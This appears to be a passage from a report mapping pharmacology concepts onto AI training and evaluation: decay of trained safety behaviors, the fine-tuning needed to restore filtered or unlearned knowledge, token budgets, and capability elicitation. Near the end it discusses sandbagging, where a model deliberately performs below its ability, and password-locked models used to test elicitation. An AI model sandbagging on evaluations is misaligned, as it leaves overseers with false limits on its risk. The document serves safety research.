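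How much a model forgets also depends on what it is trained on next. When training continued on new text, the small model eventually lost its whole advantage on questions it had been trained on 144 times. When training instead repeated the same 100 million tokens, forgetting leveled off and part of the advantage remained.

Training a larger model, OLMo-7B, on benchmark questions four times raised its accuracy by an average of 17 percentage points, and 25,000 further training steps removed 87% of that gain. If the gain decayed exponentially, its half-life was about 8,500 steps. In OLMo-1B, which has about a sixth as many parameters, the gain faded in much the same way over about a sixth as many tokens. A drug's half-life is proportional to its volume of distribution if clearance is constant, so the number of parameters might be a counterpart to volume, though two models are too few to establish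 this.

Studies of fine-tuning mostly find power laws, which have no constant half-life. Bethune and colleagues fine-tuned models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters on 12 kinds of text, in 1,500 runs, and measured how much worse they became at predicting their original pretraining data. Apart from a small constant, the increase in loss followed

forgetting = A · D^β / ((1 + B·p) · N)^α

D is the number of different fine-tuning tokens, N is the number of parameters, p is the share of pretraining data mixed in, and the other letters are constants fitted for each kind of text. For scientific papers β was 0.30, so every tenfold increase in fine-tuning data doubled the forgetting. Exponential forgetting would have grown in proportion to the amount of data at first and then flattened.

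These results compare separate runs, each measured at the point where it scored best on new text similar to the fine-tuning data, so they don't follow one model over time. An earlier paper, *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2024), included the number of training steps and also found that forgetting follows a power law. The forgetting affected both safety and reasoning.

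Mixing in a little pretraining data prevents most of the loss. With p at 1%, the fitted formula gives about 75% less forgetting for scientific papers and 96% less for mathematics problems. This is like a maintenance dose, which replaces a drug as the body clears it. A developer who wants a safety behavior to last could similarly try including some of the original safety data in every later round of training.

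Souly and colleagues implanted a behavior in three ways, each of which worked almost every time at first, and then continued training on clean data. One version faded faster than another early on but was stronger after 3,000 steps. This counts against a single half-life, because two exponential curves that start at the same height cannot cross later. A drug that moves quickly from the blood into fat and then slowly leaks back can produce such a pattern, and pharmacologists model such drugs with two or more compartments. Three curves are too few to tell whether a two-compartment model would work here.

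Daga and Ramu (2026), in *Not All Forgetting Is Equal*, tested the exponential on individual training examples. They fine-tuned two image classifiers on retinal scans and bird photographs, and recorded after every pass through the data whether the model classified each image correctly. An exponential can describe forgetting only when the model learns an image and then steadily loses it, which happened with 0.1% to 0.8% of images. For images that the model forgot at least once, the exponential fitted no better than a flat line. A power law failed too, because models often relearned what they had forgotten.

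This is only indirect evidence about later fine-tuning, because Daga and Ramu studied forgetting within a single training run, where the model keeps training on every image. They also note that an average can fall smoothly while individual items are forgotten and relearned. A power law may therefore summarize average forgetting reasonably well but be of little use for predicting when a model will lose a particular skill.

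### How long a trained behavior lasts

Behaviors that developers deliberately add can fade quickly, but the size of the loss depends on the comparison used. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) tested several ways of training models not to follow cues in a prompt. After 125 steps of harmless fine-tuning, Gemma models had lost between 19% and 45% of the improvement from this training. If the loss were exponential, its half-life would be roughly 140 to 420 steps.

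But the same fine-tuning also made the untreated model follow cues more often. After subtracting that change, the researchers could not distinguish the loss from zero for any of the Gemma methods. The apparent clearance was mostly a general effect of the fine-tuning. Estimating persistence therefore requires an untreated model as a control, as a drug trial requires a placebo group.

In other cases the behavior does disappear. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, studied Qwen3-32B after fine-tuning meant to reduce self-interested misbehavior in test scenarios, which had also lowered its score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. After further training on ordinary instructions and answers written by Qwen itself, the science score recovered but the good behavior eroded. When the same kind of data was mixed in from the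 start, the model kept the good behavior and most of its science score.

The same later training thus removed a behavior and restored a capability. De la Fuente and Conmy also found that the behavior survived better if the model had first trained on documents about the principles behind it. A drug's half-life varies between patients but doesn't usually depend on how the first dose entered the blood. For AI models, a measured rate of loss probably applies only to the behavior, installation method and later data for which it was measured.

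A behavior can also disappear while whatever produced it remains in the weights. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) reports that models trained on repeated solutions seemed to lose their mathematical skill after further training, but it came back after training that taught only the answer format. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) tracked behavior and weights separately in five models whose weights the researchers had edited, and found that normal behavior can return without the edit being reversed.

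A pharmacologist can take a blood sample to find out whether a drug has left the body or merely stopped working. Nobody has an equally reliable test for an ability in a model's weights, so an evaluator who sees a dangerous ability stop appearing after fine-tuning shouldn't assume the model has lost it.

### Test-time compute ends with the session

Test-time compute is the kind of compute most like a drug that wears off, although its effect ends all at once. A model that reasons about a problem for a million tokens has the same weights afterward, and a new session normally starts without any of that reasoning.

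Within a session, the effect of earlier text can fade gradually. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) measured how long a prompt influences the internal activity of two small Pythia models as they process more text. The influence fell roughly as a power of the number of tokens, with exponents of about 0.5 to 0.75 in the deeper layers, so here too the half-life isn't constant, at least in small models. With an exponent of 0.5, an influence that halves between token 100 and token 400 doesn't halve again until token 1,600, whereas with a constant half-life it would halve again by token 700.

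The effects of compute used in one session carry over to later sessions mainly through saved results. If an agent uses 100 million tokens to find a way into a network and writes down the method, the next session can start from those notes and may need only a small fraction of the tokens. A developer can also train a model on transcripts of successful attempts, so that the effect of the test-time compute persists in the weights. An evaluator who starts every test from a blank session will overestimate the tokens needed by someone who keeps notes. No published study appears to measure how long such notes stay useful.

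### Which terms carry over

| Pharmacokinetic term | Closest counterpart | Whether researchers can measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Dose | Examples for an implanted behavior, FLOP for pretraining, tokens for test-time compute | Yes, but no fixed rate converts one unit into another |
| Share of the dose absorbed | Value of repeated text relative to new text | Yes, for pretraining |
| Concentration in the blood | Pretraining loss | Yes, but it misses reinforcement learning |
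| Volume | Number of parameters | Only a hint, from two OLMo models |
| Clearance | Loss per step of further training | Yes, with an untreated control, for one behavior and one kind of later data |
| Constant half-life | None | Most of the evidence is against it |
| Elimination over time | None | Weights don't change on their own |

Training has no equivalent of a drug's half-life, and this difference matters most in practice. Doctors use the half-life to calculate when it will be safe to give another drug. Because a developer can't calculate when further training will have worn away a safety behavior, they have to run the planned training on a copy of the model and test the result.

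## How fine-tuning trades against pretraining, and how much restores a removed capability

Many people can fine-tune a model that they couldn't afford to pretrain, so the pretraining compute needed for a capability depends on how much fine-tuning someone adds later. If fine-tuning substituted for pretraining at a stable rate, an evaluator could convert one into the other and use a single threshold for both. A developer who removes dangerous knowledge from a model before publishing its weights has a similar question to answer, which is how much fine-tuning other people would need to restore it.

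### Lines of equal effect

Pharmacologists describe trades between two drugs with an isobole, a line through all the combinations of doses that produce the same effect. Suppose that 100 mg of one painkiller gives a patient as much relief as 20 mg of another. If the drugs are interchangeable, doses a and b together give that relief whenever

a/100 + b/20 = 1

This isobole is a straight line, so 5 mg of the first drug always replaces 1 mg of the second. A mixture of 50 mg of the first and 10 mg of the second should work as well as a full dose of either drug. If 30 mg and 6 mg are enough, the drugs strengthen each other, and the isobole bends toward the origin.

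Some drugs do nothing alone but strengthen another drug, so no amount of them can replace it completely. Fine-tuning is probably like this, since a few hundred examples would do little for a network with no pretraining. The amount of pretraining that a given amount of fine-tuning can replace must therefore vary, but it might still follow a rule that researchers can measure.

### How fine-tuning moves the point of emergence

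Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, proposed such a rule. They studied tasks on which models score no better than chance until their pretraining loss falls to a certain level, the point of emergence. Researchers dispute whether such jumps are real, but on two of the tasks the jump also appeared in a continuous metric. Fine-tuning on a task moved the point of emergence toward weaker models, and more fine-tuning data moved it further. Snell and colleagues model the score as

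Perf = A · max(E(D) − L, 0) + B

L is the model's pretraining loss and B is the score from guessing. E(D) is the loss at which the skill emerges after fine-tuning on D examples, and A is how fast the score rises once the loss is lower than that. The point of emergence follows

E(D) = k · (log D)^a + C

where k, a and C are constants fitted for each task.

E(D) is an isobole, though Snell and colleagues don't use the term. At any combination of D and L with L = E(D), a model is at the point where the skill starts to appear. The combinations that give a higher score P lie on the same curve, lowered by (P − B)/A.

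In an invented example, k is 0.005, a is 2, C is 1.90 and the logarithm is natural. Suppose also that ten times as much pretraining compute lowers the loss by 0.25, the difference between Meta's LLaMA 2 models with 7 and 70 billion parameters.

| Examples | Loss at which the skill emerges | Pretraining compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| 6, in the prompt only | 1.92 | 100% |
| 60 | 1.98 | 54% |
| 600 | 2.10 | 18% |
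| 6,000 | 2.28 | 4% |

The first 54 extra examples save almost half of the original compute, and the last 5,400 save only 14% of it. But the proportional saving grows with more data, since the first tenfold increase cuts the compute by a factor of 1.9 and the last cuts it by a factor of 5. With a = 1, every tenfold increase would cut the compute by the same factor, which is the closest this rule comes to a stable exchange rate.

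### How well the rule predicts

Snell and colleagues tested the rule on four benchmarks: MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (school mathematics), CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) and CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical). They used the open OpenLLaMA models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, including copies saved during training. None of the 3-billion-parameter copies had clearly acquired any of the skills. They fine-tuned six to nine of these copies on different amounts of data, fitted the rule, and extended it down to the handful of examples in a prompt. They then compared the prediction with the larger models, which had acquired the skills without fine-tuning.

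All four predictions were within 0.07 nats (the unit of loss) of the true point of emergence, and the researchers counted anything within 0.1 nats as a success. As a rough guide to the size of that margin, the LLaMA 2 models with 13 and 34 billion parameters differ by 0.1 nats in loss and by a factor of 2.6 in compute.

To test how early a prediction could succeed, the researchers removed the most heavily trained copies from the fit. They could predict emergence 4.3 times the compute ahead on MMLU, 3.9 times on GSM8K, 2.3 times on CoLA and 1.9 times on CommonsenseQA. The MMLU and GSM8K figures exceed the 2.8-fold extrapolation of reinforcement learning described earlier, even though this problem is harder because the unmodified models still scored near chance. Snell and colleagues note that OpenAI has predicted performance 1,000 times the compute ahead for skills that are already improving.

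Small changes to the data could greatly increase the prediction error. On CommonsenseQA, leaving out the last of the nine saved copies raised the error from 0.003 to 0.985 nats, four times the difference between the smallest and largest LLaMA 2 models. The fit also used two random samples of fine-tuning data at each size, and the error was 1.557 nats using only the first sample and 0.035 using only the second. An evaluator without larger models to check against could not tell from the prediction alone which sample to trust.

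The exchange rate also depends on the pretraining data. A second OpenLLaMA series, trained on a different mixture of text, acquired the MMLU skill at a loss 0.09 nats higher than the original series did, measured on the same held-out text. The rule correctly predicted which series would acquire it first.

Snell and colleagues also applied the rule to the difficult programming problems in APPS, a task closer to a modern concern. The largest LLaMA 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved only 0.16% of them. The rule predicted that the skill would emerge at about 325 billion parameters (range 250 to 500 billion, or 225 to 830 billion with another way of estimating the uncertainty). Nobody can check this prediction, because Meta never released a larger model trained on the same data.

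### What later work adds

Snell and colleagues did not know why fine-tuning moves the point of emergence. It might speed up a change that more pretraining would have caused anyway, or it might bring out an ability the model already has. They found that changing the weights seems to matter. LoRA at its lowest setting, which changes the weights very little, moved the point about as far as full fine-tuning. Training only a short prefix to the prompt raised the scores of models that already had the skill but did not move the point. In pharmacological terms, the prefix increased the efficacy of pretraining but not its potency.

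Donoway and colleagues' work on elicitation and teaching suggests that each explanation could be right for some tasks, with very different exchange rates for the two kinds of task. A rule fitted to one kind would therefore predict the other poorly.

All the OpenLLaMA copies used in a fit came from a single training run, so the fitted isobole describes that run. Zhao and colleagues' experiments with random seeds suggest that another run with the same compute might have acquired the skill earlier or later. The rate at which fine-tuning trades against pretraining also changes as developers get better at post-training, since Zhang and colleagues found that the best mathematics scores kept rising at the same pretraining compute.

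A fitted isobole is therefore useful only within one task, one model family and a few doublings of compute. It doesn't give a general conversion between fine-tuning examples and FLOP.

### Antagonists and dose ratios

A defense against fine-tuning can be described as an antagonist, which in pharmacology is a drug that blocks the action of another. Naloxone, which paramedics give for opioid overdoses, competes with the opioid for the same receptors and binds to them without activating them. It is therefore called a competitive antagonist, and a large enough dose of the opioid can overcome it.

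Suppose the antagonist has concentration [B] and dissociation constant K. An opioid with concentration C and dissociation constant Kd then occupies this share of the receptors:

C / (C + Kd · (1 + [B]/K))

This is the ordinary binding formula with Kd multiplied by 1 + [B]/K. Reaching any given response therefore takes 1 + [B]/K times as much opioid as before. That factor is the dose ratio r, which gives the Schild equation:

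r − 1 = [B]/K

The patient needs twice as much opioid for the same effect when [B] equals K, and ten times as much when [B] is nine times K. On a plot against log dose, the curve moves to the right without changing shape. Other antagonists lower the ceiling instead. The table compares the two kinds of antagonist for a drug with a ceiling of 100, a midpoint of 10 and a Hill coefficient of 1.

| Response | Dose without antagonist | Competitive antagonist, r = 10 | Antagonist that halves the ceiling |
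|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 11 (ratio 10) | 2.5 (ratio 2.3) |
| 25 | 3.3 | 33 (ratio 10) | 10 (ratio 3) |
| 40 | 6.7 | 67 (ratio 10) | 40 (ratio 6) |
| 60 | 15 | 150 (ratio 10) | No dose is enough |

A single ratio fully describes the effect of a competitive antagonist, but for a noncompetitive one, a ratio measured at a response of 10 would badly understate the protection at a response of 40.

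If a defense worked like a competitive antagonist, a developer could measure how much it multiplies the fine-tuning needed to restore a little of a capability, then apply the same ratio to a dangerous level. Researchers who build defenses often report such ratios, so it matters whether the ratios stay constant at higher levels of the capability.

### Three studies of removed knowledge

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) filtered documents related to biological threats out of the pretraining data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The stronger of its two filters removed about 8% of the documents. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on biothreat-related text for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The response they measured was accuracy on biology questions that serve as a harmless proxy for dangerous knowledge. The filtered models remained substantially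 resistant throughout, withstanding over ten times as much fine-tuning as existing defenses added after pretraining.

This result gives a lower bound on the dose, so it cannot show whether more fine-tuning would eventually overcome the filtering or whether the filtering lowered the ceiling. O'Brien and colleagues point out that 300 million tokens is not much, and that an attacker who can run 100 steps can cheaply run thousands more. They expect good data to be harder to obtain than the extra training, since the harmless proxy documents and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. The filtered models could also use the missing knowledge when a passage in the prompt supplied it, which a dose ratio for fine-tuning does not measure.

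In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, because their models were too small to show dangerous capabilities. They compared removing whole documents with removing individual medical tokens. Their most effective method replaced each medical token with a placeholder that gave the model no training signal.

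For their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, this caused a 7,000-fold slowdown, meaning that an unfiltered model would need only 1/7,000 of the compute to predict medical text equally well. Removing whole documents caused about a 30-fold slowdown. The 7,000-fold figure is probably an extrapolation, because the models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, which is only about a 900-fold range of compute. An unfiltered model with 1/7,000 of the largest model's compute would fall below the smallest model in that range.

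The slowdown is a dose ratio for pretraining compute and doesn't apply to fine-tuning. Rathi and Radford measured how many tokens of medical fine-tuning each model needed to match the unfiltered model's loss on medical text. The model trained without medical tokens had a pretraining slowdown about 230 times that of the model trained without medical documents, but it needed only roughly nine times as many fine-tuning tokens.

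In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used the same medical proxy and added active suppression to filtering. They removed the most medical 20% of the corpus. After every 50 steps of ordinary pretraining, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. They then counted how many tokens of PubMed, a collection of medical papers, each model would need to match the PubMed loss of an unfiltered model of the same size.

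| Parameters | Filtering alone | Filtering and suppression | Ratio | Second dose as a share of pretraining tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13M tokens | 0.39M tokens | 3.05 | 0.017% |
| 224 million | 0.12M | 0.47M | 4.07 | 0.010% |
| 521 million | 0.12M | 1.58M | 13.53 | 0.015% |
| 1,030 million | 0.10M | 2.09M | 20.36 | 0.010% |

The rise from 3 to 20 is large, but the 20 is uncertain. Each fine-tuning step used 40,960 tokens, so 0.10 million tokens is two or three steps. The ratio would be about 26 at exactly two steps and 17 at exactly three. The researchers also used a weaker suppression setting for the largest model than for the others, and they pretrained each model only once.

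The trend nevertheless seems real at these sizes, because the dose needed to overcome suppression grew more than fivefold. But the dose did not grow as a share of the pretraining data. An attacker still needs only about one ten-thousandth as many tokens for the largest model as its developer used to pretrain it. Glarou and Jaggi caution that their results do not establish the same trend for larger models or for truly hazardous capabilities.

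### Whether the curves shift in parallel

The curves in these studies mostly fail the pharmacologist's test. Rathi and Radford found that loss on medical text falls more slowly with compute in filtered models, so their curve has a different slope from that of unfiltered models. Suppose, for illustration, that loss falls with compute to the power of 0.10 without filtering and 0.05 with it. Lowering the loss by 10% then takes 2.9 times as much compute without filtering and 8.2 times as much with it, so the dose ratio rises 2.9-fold. The 7,000-fold slowdown therefore applies to one level of medical skill, and it would probably be larger at higher levels.

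Unlearning, which means training a finished model to lose certain knowledge, departs from the parallel pattern in a different way. Both medical studies used a method called RMU, which scrambles the model's internal activity on the unwanted subject. In Rathi and Radford's tests, the RMU model started with about three times the loss of the model trained without medical tokens. But its loss fell steeply within a few steps, and it matched the unfiltered model with one-thirteenth as many tokens as the model trained without medical tokens needed. The two models' loss curves cross, so no single dose ratio can relate them.

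In the tests by Glarou and Jaggi, RMU added only 0.04 to 0.05 million tokens to the dose at every model size, or about one fine-tuning step. A fixed delay like this multiplies the dose by about 1.4 when the target takes two or three steps to reach, and by 1.01 when it takes a hundred. A competitive antagonist would multiply the dose by the same factor in both cases, so RMU looks more like a one-time obstacle for the attacker.

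The evidence on suppression is less complete, because the published ratios cover only one level of PubMed loss. Even so, the curves for suppression and for filtering alone cannot be parallel, because they start at different heights. For the models with 521 million parameters, Glarou and Jaggi report that PubMed loss before fine-tuning was 11.10 above the unfiltered model's with suppression and 0.23 above with filtering alone. A competitive antagonist, by contrast, has no effect of its own, so it leaves the response at zero dose unchanged.

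A second measure of medical skill is also evidence against a single ratio. Glarou and Jaggi recorded each model's loss on the correct answers to medical questions when that model first matched the unfiltered model on PubMed text. The table gives each model's remaining gap from the unfiltered model.

| Parameters | Filtering, before fine-tuning | Filtering, after matching on PubMed | Suppression, after matching on PubMed |
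|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 1.36 | 1.39 | 2.84 |
| 224 million | 1.26 | 1.32 | 2.71 |
| 521 million | 1.37 | 1.54 | 2.32 |

A suppressed model given 13.5 times as many tokens matched the filtered model at predicting text but was still well behind at answering questions. Suppression must therefore multiply the required dose by a larger factor for answering questions than for predicting text.

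A bigger problem with the measure is that fine-tuning restored the filtered models' ability to predict medical papers but brought them no closer to answering medical questions. The 0.10 and 2.09 million tokens are therefore doses for restoring a writing style and vocabulary as much as medical knowledge. This may help explain why filtering seems so much stronger in the study by O'Brien and colleagues, where it held up through 305 million tokens of fine-tuning. They measured the ability to answer questions, which recovers later. Their models were also larger and, unlike Glarou and Jaggi, they didn't search for the most effective attack on each model.

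The Schild equation also predicts that r − 1 keeps growing in proportion to the amount of antagonist. Glarou and Jaggi varied the strength of suppression and found that the ratio rose at first and then leveled off, while the damage to the model's general abilities continued to grow. Pharmacologists see a dose ratio level off when an antagonist binds to a separate site on the receptor and makes the other drug bind less tightly, but only up to a limit. Nobody has identified a comparable site in a language model, but a developer similarly cannot get unlimited protection by increasing the strength of suppression.

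### Comparing defenses across studies

The two medical studies seem to disagree about unlearning. Glarou and Jaggi found that a model treated with RMU needed 1.47 times as many fine-tuning tokens as a model trained on filtered documents, while Rathi and Radford found that it needed only two-thirds as many.

The difference in starting models probably explains most of this. Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU to a model they had already filtered, so their ratio measures what unlearning adds to filtering. Rathi and Radford treat unlearning as an alternative to filtering and presumably applied it to an unfiltered model. That model would still have contained the medical knowledge in some form, so fine-tuning would only have had to bring it out.

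An unfiltered model would be the natural reference, but it already has the capability, so the dose it needs is zero, and a ratio can't have zero as its denominator. Researchers have to compare one defense with another instead. The choice of reference then matters a lot, because a stronger reference makes every other defense look weaker. Glarou and Jaggi set their document filter to catch 99% of medical documents, even though more than half of what it removed was not medical. Compared with that filter, removing individual tokens raised the required dose only 2.16-fold at a billion parameters. Rathi and Radford used a document filter that balanced missing medical documents against removing non-medical ones, and they found about a ninefold increase at 1.8 billion parameters.

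A high loss before fine-tuning is also a poor guide to how much fine-tuning a defense will withstand. Glarou and Jaggi tried two versions of suppression on their smallest model that differed only in how the optimizer, the program that adjusts the weights, kept its records. The first raised the loss on PubMed by 0.47 and the second by 10.99. Undoing them took 1.66 and 1.62 times as many tokens, respectively, as undoing filtering alone. An evaluator who tested only the released models would have judged the second defense far stronger, although fine-tuning removed it about as quickly as the first.

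For a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights, the number of fine-tuning tokens needed to reach a dangerous score is more useful than a ratio between two defenses. The ratio changes with the level and kind of skill, so the developer has to measure that number on a test close to the capability of concern, and fine-tune until the model reaches the score or the budget runs out.

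## Whether a failed test means no capability or too small a budget

Suppose a drug works in half of patients at 10 mg, with a Hill coefficient of 2. At 1 mg it works in only 1% of them, so a trial that gives 1 mg to 50 patients has a 61% chance of seeing no effect. At 20 mg it would work in 80%. Seeing no effect in the trial would correctly suggest that the drug rarely works at 1 mg, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the drug is inactive.

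An AI evaluator who gives a model too few tokens or too little fine-tuning can wrongly conclude that it lacks a capability. Drug researchers guard against the same mistake with two methods that evaluators can also use. They test a range of doses, and they can also include a drug already known to work. If even that drug seems to fail, the trial could not have detected an effect.

### Raising the token budget

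*More compute, more capability*, a 2026 study by the AI Security Institute (AISI), tested frontier models at a range of token budgets. On AISI's narrow cyber tasks, which are self-contained exercises in finding and exploiting a weakness, success rose steadily with the budget. About 8% of the tasks took models at least 10 million tokens to solve, and some took up to 50 million. AISI normally stops models at 2.5 million tokens when it compares them over time.

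The Last Ones is a much longer test, a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped at 20 million would have recorded no completions, even for the version of Claude Mythos Preview that completed it in 6 of 10 attempts in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

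*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) covers five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. Six models attempted each task ten times, and in half of the attempts they were told whether each answer was correct. They could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. When an attempt grew too long for the model to read at once, a summary replaced the earlier text.

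| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

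The usual budget was therefore far too small on two benchmarks and nearly sufficient on the other three, at least for this way of running the models. Readers of published scores often can't tell which case applies, because 42 of the 61 sources that McFadyen and colleagues checked gave no token budget.

Newer models gained more from large budgets, mainly because they solved harder tasks and solved them more consistently. They used fewer tokens per solution on some benchmarks but not others. In pharmacological terms, newer models differ from older ones more in efficacy than in potency, so a test at a small budget can miss much of the difference between them.

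### Time horizons

A time horizon measures a model's skill by the length of the tasks it can complete, where length is the time a skilled human takes. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures time horizons with 228 software tasks, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026). Researchers fit a logistic curve to the model's success rate against the logarithm of human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve passes 50%, which is about 4 minutes for GPT-4.

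If h is the 50% horizon, the fitted chance of success on a task that takes a human time t is

P(t) = h^n / (h^n + t^n)

This is a falling Hill curve with midpoint h, except that t measures task difficulty rather than dose. When n is 1, a model with a 50% horizon of 4 hours has an 80% horizon of 1 hour.

AISI uses the 80% horizon for its cyber tasks. At the current frontier, increasing the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the estimated horizon from about 2 hours to 14. For models released over the previous year, the trend in horizons was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. For example, a horizon that doubles every 4.7 months grows about sixfold in a year. If the trend were 60% steeper, it would double every 2.9 months and grow about 17-fold.

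The direction of this result is well supported, but the 14 hours could be far off. In AISI's earlier description of the cyber tasks, the longest took 12 hours and only six took eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even when capped at 2.5 million tokens. AISI wrote then that without the cap, success rates were too high to calculate a horizon. The later estimate used a penalized fit, which discourages extreme values, so it depends partly on the penalty.

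Some of the apparent gain may also come from how researchers draw the curves. McFadyen and colleagues read their scores at small budgets from long runs, which could make those scores too low. METR (2026) points out that cutting off a long run at 2.5 million tokens differs from running an agent told it has only 2.5 million, because an agent told it has 50 million might use the first few million to explore. METR is unsure how large this effect is.

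### The smallest budget that solves a task

A fixed budget cuts off long tasks first. To see how the required budget grows, AISI took 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of its own cyber tasks and found the fewest tokens with which any observed agent had solved each one. These minimum budgets roughly follow a power law in human time:

tokens = k · t^b, with b between about 0.7 and 1.0

Suppose a one-hour task needs at least 1 million tokens.

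| Human time | Minimum budget, b = 0.7 | Minimum budget, b = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1 million | 1 million |
| 8 hours | 4.3 million | 8 million |
| 20 hours | 8.1 million | 20 million |
| 40 hours | 13 million | 40 million |

Individual tasks can fall far from such a line. Mythos Preview needed at most 2.5 million tokens for cyber tasks of eight hours or more, while The Last Ones took at least 30 million. AISI's rule of thumb is thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long task. These figures rise faster than the power law with b = 1.0, under which a task that takes 60 times as long needs 60 times as many tokens. An evaluator should therefore measure k and b on the model and tasks in question.

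The true exponent may also be higher than the fitted one, because the fit can include only tasks that some agent solved. It leaves out tasks that needed more tokens than the researchers allowed, and those are probably mostly long tasks.

*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) similarly found that the number of tokens that models used per correct answer grew more slowly than the time humans took to solve the problem. The models were limited on hard problems mainly by reliability, because their chance of success fell roughly exponentially as the human solving time increased.

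A minimum budget is more useful for rejecting negative results than for confirming them. If a model fails with fewer tokens than any agent has needed for a task of that length, the failure is almost no evidence that the model lacks the capability. Failing with slightly more tokens is not strong evidence either, because the minimum is the fewest tokens used in any success across many agents and attempts.

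### When a flat curve means a limit

More tokens do not always improve performance. AISI gives the example of HealthBench, where every model's performance leveled off within the usual budget. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, and helps little when feedback is weak.

But very few of the HealthBench runs came close to using 10 million tokens. More than 99% were stopped by a rule that ended a run when the model kept giving essentially the same answer. The flat curve shows that the models ran out of new answers, and a different way of organizing the work might have led them to produce more. When McFadyen and colleagues divided the same total budget among ten independent attempts and counted only the best answer, the share of tasks with an above-median answer rose from 50% to 78%. To benefit from this, a user would need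 some way to recognize the best answer.

McFadyen and colleagues consider a curve level if it rises by less than 1 percentage point per tenfold increase, measured over the last doubling of tokens. By this rule, all ten models tested on the narrow cyber tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. Three of the five tested on The Last Ones were still improving at 100 million.

The rule is stricter for large tests than for small ones. The cyber tests had 71 tasks with five runs each, so two extra successes during the last doubling of the budget are enough to count as improvement. The FrontierMath test had only 12 tasks, or 60 runs for each type of feedback. Even if the runs were independent, seeing no new successes in 60 runs during the last doubling would be compatible with a true rate of almost 5%, or 16 percentage points per tenfold increase in budget.

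A curve that stays at zero is harder to interpret. At 20 million tokens, the curve for completing The Last Ones was flat for every model, just as a Hill curve is nearly flat at very low doses. Measuring partial progress can help, because The Last Ones has 32 steps and the number completed can rise long before a model finishes. Mythos Preview leveled off at a high number of steps, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 leveled off at a low number, which McFadyen and colleagues interpret as a limit of the model.

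Performance often seems to level off once budgets are large enough. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* found that, in every release period it examined, performance stopped rising past some number of tokens.

### When fine-tuning bounds the risk

A failed test after fine-tuning may also mean that the dose was too small, or that the model is hiding what it can do. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes a capability evaluation as a way to set an upper limit on the harm a model could do in a particular deployment. The developer chooses a measure of harm, builds a stand-in task, elicits the model's best performance on it, and extrapolates to the deployment. If the developer fails to elicit the model's best performance, the limit is too low.

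Redwood, an AI safety organization, focuses on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs worse than it can. Fine-tuning should prevent this if the model also sandbags on the training tasks and the training removes the behavior. With few tasks, the training may miss the sandbagging. In Redwood's example, a developer has ten dangerous tasks, trains on five and tests on the other five. If the model sandbags only on a task about colluding with other AI systems, and that task is in the test set, the training never corrects the sandbagging.

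When the training tasks do include the behavior, a small dose might be enough. "Do not sandbag" is a simple rule, and Redwood notes that developers can remove a model's refusals, another simple behavior, with very few examples. This fits Donoway and colleagues' finding that a few bits can bring out an existing ability. But human expert demonstrations are expensive, and a developer who can afford only a handful may not have enough if the model learns little from each.

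Other problems would remain even with unlimited demonstrations. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, agents check their score about eight times as often as human experts do, so training them to imitate humans could make them worse. Reinforcement learning doesn't rely on imitation, but a model might never try its best strategy, either on purpose or because there are too many to explore. Redwood also considers a model that learns during a month-long task. Training may fail to bring out this ability because the available methods work poorly on such long tasks.

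In dose-response terms, slow learning moves the curve's midpoint to the right, so more fine-tuning eventually overcomes it, whereas bad demonstrations lower the ceiling, so adding more of the same won't help. A developer who sees the score level off at a low value can't tell from the curve whether the model lacks the ability or the demonstrations were bad.

### Positive controls

A positive control is a test on something that should give a positive result. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), the control is a model that researchers trained to show an ability only when the prompt contains a password. They check whether an elicitation method can bring out the ability without the password. If it can't, its failure on an ordinary model is only weak evidence that the model lacks the ability.

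In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) tested several methods this way, using ordinary password-locked models and a new kind that was harder to unlock. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability in both kinds, while activation steering failed. On a coding task, only fine-tuning recovered it from the harder kind. An evaluator who relied on prompts would have wrongly concluded that this model could not write the code. Hofstätter and colleagues recommend fine-tuning whenever possible.

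A control could also show how large the dose needs to be. Suppose a locked model recovers its known score after 200 training examples. If an ordinary model still fails after 50, the evaluator has learned very little. Failure after 2,000 is much better evidence that the model lacks the capability, provided the capability would be about as easy to unlock in it as in the locked model.

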